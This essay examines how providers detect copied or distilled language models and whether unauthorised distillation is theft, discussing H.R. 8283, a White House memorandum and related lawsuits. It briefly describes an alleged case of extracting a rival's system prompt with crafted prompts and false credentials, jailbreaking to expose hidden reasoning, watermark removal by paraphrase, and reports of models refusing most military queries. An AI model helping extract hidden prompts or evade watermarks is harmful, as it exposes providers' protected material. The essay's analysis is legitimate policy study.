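*KinGuard* (2026) uses a less conspicuous fingerprint. The owner trains the model on a set of special texts, then gives the suspect model the first half of each and checks how well it predicts the rest, compared with how well it predicts other texts. The score is based on the AUC, the chance that a random fingerprint text scores higher than a random comparison text. The paper calls this a "fingerprint success rate", the same name it uses for other methods' reply rates, but the two aren't comparable. An AUC of 0.5 is no evidence of copying, even though a suspect that gave the right random digits half the time would almost certainly be a copy.

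Yoon and colleagues say that planted fingerprints often fail to survive long further training. Merging could also weaken them if only one of the merged models had learned the secret replies. Fingerprints are also poor at detecting distillation, because the student model learns a secret reply only if the distiller happens to send the secret prompt.

An owner who did not plant a watermark or fingerprint in its model can still test for copying by using the order of its training data. Models tend to memorize text seen late in training better than text seen early. If the owner shuffled its documents at random, an independently trained model's predictions should not correlate with that order, while a copy may still assign higher probability to the later documents. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) develops tests of this kind for whether a model, or a piece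 of text, is independent of the owner's model. The tests are exact, so the examiner can choose the rate of false accusations in advance.

These tests are somewhat expensive because they require either obtaining many tokens from the suspect model or retraining several models. An outside expert would also need part of the owner's training record. The paper suggests that the owner disclose only something harmless, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

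A watermark marks the text a model writes. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into green and red tokens, and the model slightly favours the green ones. If half the tokens are green, unmarked text should be about half green, and the test statistic is:

z = (green tokens − n ÷ 2) ÷ (√n ÷ 2)

If a passage of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones, z is 30 ÷ 7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would score that high. Rewriting the passage with another model removes the pattern. Attackers can also imitate a provider's watermark to incriminate the provider.

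A student trained on enough watermarked answers may pick up a slight preference for green tokens, which an examiner could look for in the student's writing. Further training on other text would weaken this preference. The provider would also have to rule out that the student had learned from watermarked answers that customers had posted online. Treasury Secretary Bessent's claim that Chinese models contain American "watermarks" is hard to assess without knowing which test the government used and how often it gives false alarms.

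Shared mistakes are another clue. If two models both get a four-option question wrong, they would choose the same wrong option a third of the time by chance. Even independent models will agree more often than that, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and most developers train on much of the same web text. The baseline therefore has to be the level of agreement between models known to be independent. The most useful mistakes are ones that appear in no public text.

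A model can also have more than one source. *TokenPrint* (2026), which tests a fingerprint on 32 open models, puts DeepSeek's R1 distillations in separate groups from the Qwen and Llama families because their training histories differ. DeepSeek made these distillations by training Qwen and Llama models on answers from R1. A comparison of weights should link them to Qwen or Llama but would miss the connection to R1.

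### When a model gives another's name

People often suspect distillation when a model says that it is ChatGPT or Claude, though the model may have learned to say so from web text. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) reports that some copied models have "identity characteristics strikingly similar" to the original provider's. But a model can't inspect its own origins, so it gives the reply that its training made likely, and the web is full of conversations in which an assistant introduces itself by one of those names.

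If nine in ten models trained on Claude's answers sometimes call themselves Claude, and six in ten models trained only on public web text do too, then seeing a model call itself Claude should raise a 50 per cent estimate that it was distilled from Claude to only 60 per cent. Giving the correct name is also only weak evidence that a model wasn't distilled, since a distiller can delete the teacher's name from the answers before training.

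A provider could get better evidence by putting something that appears nowhere else in its answers to suspected accounts, such as a harmless invented phrase in reply to certain questions. If a rival's model later gave the same phrase in reply to the same questions, it would be unlikely to have learned it from the web. American agencies already recommend altering answers to suspected distillers, mainly to make the answers less useful, but the alterations could also serve as markers.

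### Proving that someone used an idea

Stolen algorithmic insights leave the least trace. A better way to schedule training might make a model cheaper to train without recognisably changing its answers. A rival that used the method to train its own model would also end up with different weights, and it could write its own code from the description in a stolen document.

Litigators have difficulty proving that a rival used an AI trade secret. In Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the litigator Sarah Tishler points out that even developers can't fully explain how their models work, so an outsider can hardly say which stolen file produced which ability. She looks to earlier technology cases for kinds of indirect evidence that courts have accepted.

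Timing can be evidence of copying. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused its former chief executive and its former head of hardware of copying its source code for a new rival, AllRide. WeRide's expert said that nobody could have independently developed the driving abilities AllRide demonstrated ten weeks after the former employee's last day. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors used the bumper or the mirror. The judge considered this evidence enough for a preliminary injunction.

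Shared errors are another kind of evidence. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), the court let a claim proceed because the rival's software allegedly had the same oddities and bugs, which only wholesale copying could explain. A rival's patent applications can also be evidence if they cover closely related methods and were filed soon after the alleged theft.

All of these signs are harder to interpret in AI. Labs constantly release models with new abilities, so a sudden improvement is not suspicious on its own, and a published paper can let a rival catch up in weeks. Bugs may carry over when someone copies code, but usually not when they copy only an idea.

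Beck Reed Riden therefore advises owners to demand early that the rival preserve its engineering records, development history and messages about technical decisions. xAI's suit against OpenAI failed before a court had to examine such evidence.

An examiner would check those records for how the laboratory came to use the method. A laboratory that discovered it independently will usually have records of failed experiments, gradual changes to the code and arguments among colleagues about what to try next. Copying is much more likely if the finished settings appear in a single change, with no earlier experiments, a few days after a recruit joins from the owner's company. The owner's access logs might also show that the recruit opened the original recipe shortly before leaving.

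The records can make an innocent team look guilty or a thief look innocent. A team that took its settings from a public paper would also have no failed experiments. A careful thief could create a convincing history by first running a few tests they knew would fail. But if the rival's dated experiments show that it was working towards the method before the recruit arrived, the owner's claim will probably fail, however closely the two methods match.

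## Whether unauthorised distillation is theft

Even if a rival's own records proved that it had used false accounts to get Claude's answers and had trained a model on them, people would still disagree about whether that was theft. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, calling such campaigns "theft of U.S. intellectual property". Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote on X that their aim is "to steal American AI", according to MeriTalk.

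Chinese officials mostly deny the factual claims, but Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) disputes the label "theft". It argues that training on a stronger model's answers is standard practice, and that Americans call it theft only when Chinese companies do it.

Whether unauthorised distillation counts as theft matters in practice because trade-secret theft can bring criminal charges and sanctions, while a company that only breaks a provider's terms risks losing its account and perhaps owing damages, which are hard to collect if the company is abroad.

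### How H.R. 8283 defines the conduct

The most detailed definition so far is in a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, or H.R. 8283. People sometimes call it the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, but the official title has "Theft". The word appears nowhere else in the bill, which instead defines a "model extraction attack". This means extracting a closed-source model's capabilities without authorization in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model, where the querying does at least one of these things:

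- It gets round technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials.
- It breaks terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to replicate, develop, train or improve another model.

A model is closed-source if its owner keeps the weights private, sets terms for its use and offers it only through an API or a similar interface.

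Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from all the circumstances, because outsiders rarely see what a customer does with the answers. The bill lists four kinds of evidence: the volume, pattern, coordination or timing of the queries; their concentration on particular capabilities; the coordinated use of several accounts; and a match with another model's development timeline. Anthropic cited much the same signs in February. These are reasonable clues, but a software company whose engineers use Claude heavily while building a product could show at least three of them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told O'Brien that separating unauthorised distillation from legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

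The bill excludes training that complies with the provider's terms, falls within a permitted exception or has the owner's express authorization.

The bill would require the government to identify foreign attackers, publish a list of them and vote on whether to restrict exports to them. The president could also block their property, but the bill would not make distillation a crime. These measures apply to "entities of concern", which include foreign companies based in or controlled from China, Russia or other designated countries. The term also covers any foreign person who carries out or attempts a model extraction attack, so a Swiss company could qualify by its conduct alone, but an American company could not. The model's owner must also be American, so the bill wouldn't protect Mistral.

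The bill's drafting does not fit distillation very well. Its opening statement includes weights and architectures among the capabilities that attackers acquire, but a distiller gets neither. The bill also defines a model extraction attack in terms of querying, so on a literal reading, a hacker who copied a weight file from a server would not have carried one out. Although the bill is named after model theft, it would therefore not cover the least disputed kind, which trade-secret law already covers.

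### Where the bill stands

Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the bill on 15 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Washington think tank IAPS. A technical amendment adopted that day moved most of the work from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031 and expected penalties to affect very few additional people and entities.

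In June Huizenga tried to attach the bill to the annual defence authorization bill. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the definition of an attack, the rules for inferring purpose and the exclusion word for word. But it would have the Commerce Department assess the attacks, designate further countries and publish the list, and it would let the president impose sanctions without acting through the secretary of state. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) backed the bill and called distillation attacks a form of "AI model theft".

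The full House had passed its version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A later text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. None of its nine divisions is named after Huizenga's bill, though a broader division, such as "Other Matters", could still contain the bill's provisions. Huizenga's bill does not appear to have become law by that date, either separately or as part of the defence bill.

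### The White House memorandum and two later bills

Kratsios issued his April memorandum, NSTM-4, the day after the committee vote. According to Asia Times, he wrote that the campaigns used proxy accounts to avoid detection and jailbreaking (wording prompts so that a model breaks its own rules) "to expose proprietary information". He also conceded that models built this way, unlike a stolen weight file, "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

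NSTM-4 creates no offence. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it commits the administration to sharing information with developers, helping them coordinate, developing good defensive practice and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. IAPS notes that NSTM-4 names no specific mechanism for holding those actors accountable. NSTM-4 recognises that distillation has legitimate uses.

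In July 2026 a bipartisan group proposed a legal defence for AI developers that share information about threats. A one-page summary of the proposal, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), lists "theft" and "distillation" as separate risks. This is slight evidence that the sponsors see them as distinct, since items in such lists often overlap.

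Harrigan and George Whitesides then introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act in October. It would have NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between open models. Six months after the vote on H.R. 8283, some legislators evidently still thought the term needed defining.

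IAPS points out that H.R. 8283 does not establish that model extraction is trade-secret theft. IAPS recommends adding a clause that deems listed attackers to be connected with "significant theft of trade secrets", the phrase that the State Department later used against Linwei Ding's company. Such a clause would make more sanctions available, but it would not show that distillation meets the ordinary definition of trade-secret theft, and the need for it suggests that this is not already clear.

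### False accounts and mass querying

The most natural reason to call unauthorised distillation theft is that the distillers lied. Anthropic, OpenAI and the White House all stress the distillers' use of false accounts and proxies, and federal trade-secret law counts misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret.

However, improper means matter only if someone uses them to get a trade secret. A permitted customer could have bought the same answers and posted them online, so an individual answer is hardly secret. Someone who lies to gain access gets a service that the provider would have refused to sell them, which looks more like fraud. Federal wire-fraud law punishes people who use false statements to obtain money or property, although prosecutors would have to persuade a court that a model's answers count as property under that law.

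The providers can cite a life-insurance case in reply. Compulife sells insurance agents access to a database of premium quotes and lets the public look up individual quotes for free. Its competitors hired a hacker, whose program collected more than 43 million quotes by trying every combination of customer details for two postal areas. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that the database as a whole could still be secret even though the public could look up each quote, and that using a bot to collect far more quotes than any person could might be an improper means. The judges compared this with the aerial photography in *du Pont v. Christopher*. The trial judge then found that the defendants had misappropriated the database, and the appeals court upheld that finding in 2024.

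A provider could argue by analogy that the behaviour revealed by millions of Claude's answers is not public, even though each answer is. The analogy is weaker than it looks, for two reasons.

Compulife's database stored the quotes, so anyone who collected enough of them had part of the database. A language model doesn't store a list of answers. Sixteen million exchanges with Claude contain none of its weights and cover only a tiny share of the answers it could give. The distiller ends up with an imitation of the model, and the provider would have to explain what secret information that imitation contains.

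Compulife's free site was meant for people checking a few quotes, whereas AI developers sell automated access by the million tokens. A volume of queries that no human could manage is therefore normal for an API customer. The scale of the querying can't make it improper, but the false identities could.

*Compulife* therefore helps a provider show that a distiller used improper means, but is less help in showing that the distiller acquired a trade secret. Fudan University says there is still no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's outputs infringes intellectual property.

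### Hidden reasoning and hidden instructions

Providers have a better case when they hide something and a user uses deceptive prompts to extract it, as NSTM-4 alleges. A hidden reasoning trace is information, the provider has taken steps to withhold it, and it is valuable as training material.

In *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, a lawsuit filed in Massachusetts in February 2025, OpenEvidence applied this argument to a different kind of hidden text, the system prompt. A system prompt contains the instructions a company gives its model before the user's first question. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service that answers doctors' medical questions, alleged that an executive at Pathway, a competitor, had registered with another person's medical credentials and then entered prompts designed to extract its system prompt. It called this both trade-secret misappropriation and computer misuse. The complaint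 presents only the owner's argument, so it doesn't show how a court would decide such a case.

A defendant could argue that instructions were never well protected if clever prompts could extract them, or that such prompting is simply reverse engineering. False credentials undermine the second argument, because lawful reverse engineering begins with honest access. If the user had registered honestly, the owner's case would be harder. Misrepresentation normally means deceiving a person, and a model is not a person, so the owner might have to argue that the prompts were a form of electronic espionage.

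This argument would apply to only part of a distillation campaign. Using a security flaw to obtain reasoning traces that the provider had hidden could well be misappropriation. The argument wouldn't cover the reasoning that DeepSeek reportedly had Claude write for finished answers, because that was new text rather than a hidden trace. A developer that shows its model's reasoning to every customer, as Moonshot AI does with Kimi K3, can't call those traces secret.

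### The money saved

Anthropic complains that distillers acquire capabilities for a fraction of the cost of developing them independently. Harrigan told Johnson that rivals could stay six to twelve months behind American companies for "5 to 10% of the spend", a ten- to twentyfold saving, and overtake them later. Epoch AI guessed that the saving was severalfold but probably not tenfold, though it considered only computing power.

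Even a twentyfold cost saving would not show that a developer had stolen anything. A developer can save money by reading a rival's published paper or taking apart a product it has bought, and the law allows both. Under the federal criminal statute, the costs a thief avoids can raise the maximum fine, but only after prosecutors have proved the theft on other grounds.

American law has occasionally treated saving money by copying a competitor's work as a wrong in itself. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the Supreme Court barred a news agency from copying a competitor's fresh reports and selling them as its own, although the news was already public. Later courts narrowed the rule until it covered little beyond time-sensitive news. A provider could argue that a frontier model's lead is also time-sensitive, but courts would probably be reluctant to extend the rule because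 most competition involves imitating somebody's expensive work.

### Answers that were for sale

A distiller's simplest defence is that it bought the answers from the provider. Fudan University similarly describes distillation as learning from outputs, and cites critics who say NSTM-4 oversimplifies this into "extracting and copying". OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms have generally given customers ownership of the answers they receive, but forbidden them to use those answers to build competing models.

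A customer who distils a model without authorisation breaks a condition they accepted along with its answers. A cinema ticket likewise doesn't include permission to record the film, but recording it also infringes copyright, whatever the ticket says. It is hard to find a similar right over a model's answers, because American copyright requires a human author and the provider may have signed over whatever rights it had.

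The distiller might also claim the freedom to reverse engineer. Trade-secret law protects reverse engineering only by lawful means, so a distiller who used false accounts would find it difficult to rely on that protection. Reverse engineering also uncovers the process behind a product, and a distiller learns almost nothing about that process. Fudan University says that network design and efficiency gains can't simply transfer through distillation. That weakens the reverse-engineering defence, but it weakens the accusation of theft more, because a distiller who never learns the process has not taken that secret.

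If neither copyright nor trade-secret law applies, the developer can rely only on its contract with the user. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports legislation against industrial-scale extraction but objects to H.R. 8283's reliance on terms of service, which are private agreements that differ between providers, change often and forbid many harmless things. A company could turn permitted research into an "attack" by editing its terms. Maldonado would instead define the offence as intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

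An AI customer who breaks a promise not to train a competing model commits the same kind of wrong as someone who breaks other commercial promises, and the facts don't support calling it theft. Trade-secret cases also depend on private agreements, such as the employment contract that required Ding to keep Google's documents confidential. But that contract protected information that Google was keeping secret, whereas an AI customer can usually show the model's answers to anyone.

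Maldonado raises the same difficulty about the American government. The Defense Department's AI strategy for 2026 calls for models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military work. In one study, commercial models refused up to 98 per cent of relevant military queries. Both give agencies a reason to use training to get around the restrictions. Maldonado considers distilling a lawfully licensed model quite different from fraud, but thinks Congress should make the distinction explicit.

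### What American developers took

When Anthropic published its accusations in February, Elon Musk asked, "How dare they steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders??" Musk's company competes with Anthropic, but Fudan University makes the same argument at greater length. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to a proposed $1.5 billion settlement of a class action over roughly 7 million pirated books that it had allegedly downloaded for training. Johnson notes that media organisations, artists and others are still suing American developers over their training data.

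None of this gives a distiller permission. A person who has stolen something can still be a victim of theft, and the writers whose books Anthropic used gain nothing when another company distils Claude. But the argument does have force as a demand for consistency, because a developer that describes its own training on other people's work as learning can't easily describe training on its model's answers as theft.

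In June 2025 the court in the books case accepted that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but it let the claims over pirated copies go ahead because of how Anthropic had got them. A consistent approach to distillation would allow training on answers that a customer bought honestly, unless some other right forbade it, but would not allow getting answers through false accounts. The comparison is imperfect because the authors who sued relied on copyright, which a provider probably lacks in its model's answers.

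Fudan University's American examples vary in strength. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early academic models, did learn from the answers of OpenAI's models. The coding tool Cursor is a poor comparison because its maker built Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot had published. The company was at fault for not crediting Moonshot, and it admitted using K2.5 only after developers found the name in the tool's responses.

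### Four cases

The table applies H.R. 8283, Maldonado's narrower test and existing trade-secret law to four kinds of distillation.

| Case | "Model extraction attack" under H.R. 8283? | Account fraud plus systematic extraction? | Trade-secret theft now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paying customer trains a small classifier | Depends on the provider's terms | No | Very unlikely |
| Academics replicate a model's behaviour | Yes, if the terms forbid it | No | Unlikely |
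| A company trains on answers from a network of false accounts | Yes | Yes | Disputed, but stronger if it obtained hidden reasoning |
| A developer distils its own model | No | No | No |

Suppose an online shop pays an AI provider to label 5,000 customer emails as orders, complaints or questions, then trains a small model on those labels to do the sorting itself. OpenAI's business terms have allowed customers to train classifiers on its models' answers if they don't distribute the classifiers, and the bill's exclusion for permitted exceptions would cover this. If the shop used a provider that forbade all training on its outputs, it would be carrying out a model extraction attack. A foreign shop could in theory end up on the government's list, but 5,000 labels seem unlikely to threaten national security, and the Congressional Budget Office's forecast suggests that officials wouldn't list it.

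Stanford researchers built Alpaca in 2023 with 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, and released it for research only, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade competing models. American researchers who broke such terms today would meet the bill's definition but face no penalty under it, while a university group in Zurich doing the same work would count as an entity of concern. The Center for Data Innovation, which also published Maldonado's article, warns that laws against distillation could accidentally criminalise standard academic benchmarking. Maldonado proposes explicitly exempting academic research, security testing and open-source development.

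Vicuna is a less clear case, because its makers used conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. The definition applies to querying, and they didn't need to query ChatGPT. If that puts them outside the bill, a company could avoid the bill by buying saved conversations from ordinary users.

Distillation through false accounts meets the first two parts of the bill's definition, and usually the third. The bill also covers foreign businesses that knowingly supply such accounts, but not services that merely disguise a user's location to help people speak freely online. Proof would still be difficult because the proxies mix customers together, so an official who inferred purpose from coordinated accounts and high volume could blame the wrong customer. Maldonado expects the public list to be based mostly on what AI companies disclose, and wants the government to publish a summary of the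 evidence for each name.

A provider that has identified the company behind the accounts can strengthen its position by writing to withdraw permission. The Justice Department's charging policy treats access after a clear letter as unauthorised. If the company kept querying Claude, prosecutors could charge it with computer misuse without having to show that Claude's answers contained a trade secret.

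Maldonado's test gives sensible results in the first three cases, but it would miss a large competitor that registered under its real name, paid its bills and distilled billions of tokens in open breach of the terms. That gap may be acceptable, because the provider would know whom to sue and could close the account. A company hiding behind thousands of replaceable accounts can avoid being sued or losing access.

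DeepSeek didn't need anyone's permission to distil its own specialist versions of V4 into one model. The need for permission is less clear when the teacher model was itself distilled from another company's model, as the White House alleges Moonshot's Kimi K3 was from Claude. If Moonshot trained a smaller model on K3's answers, only the original querying of Claude would be an attack under H.R. 8283, even though the smaller model would also benefit from it.
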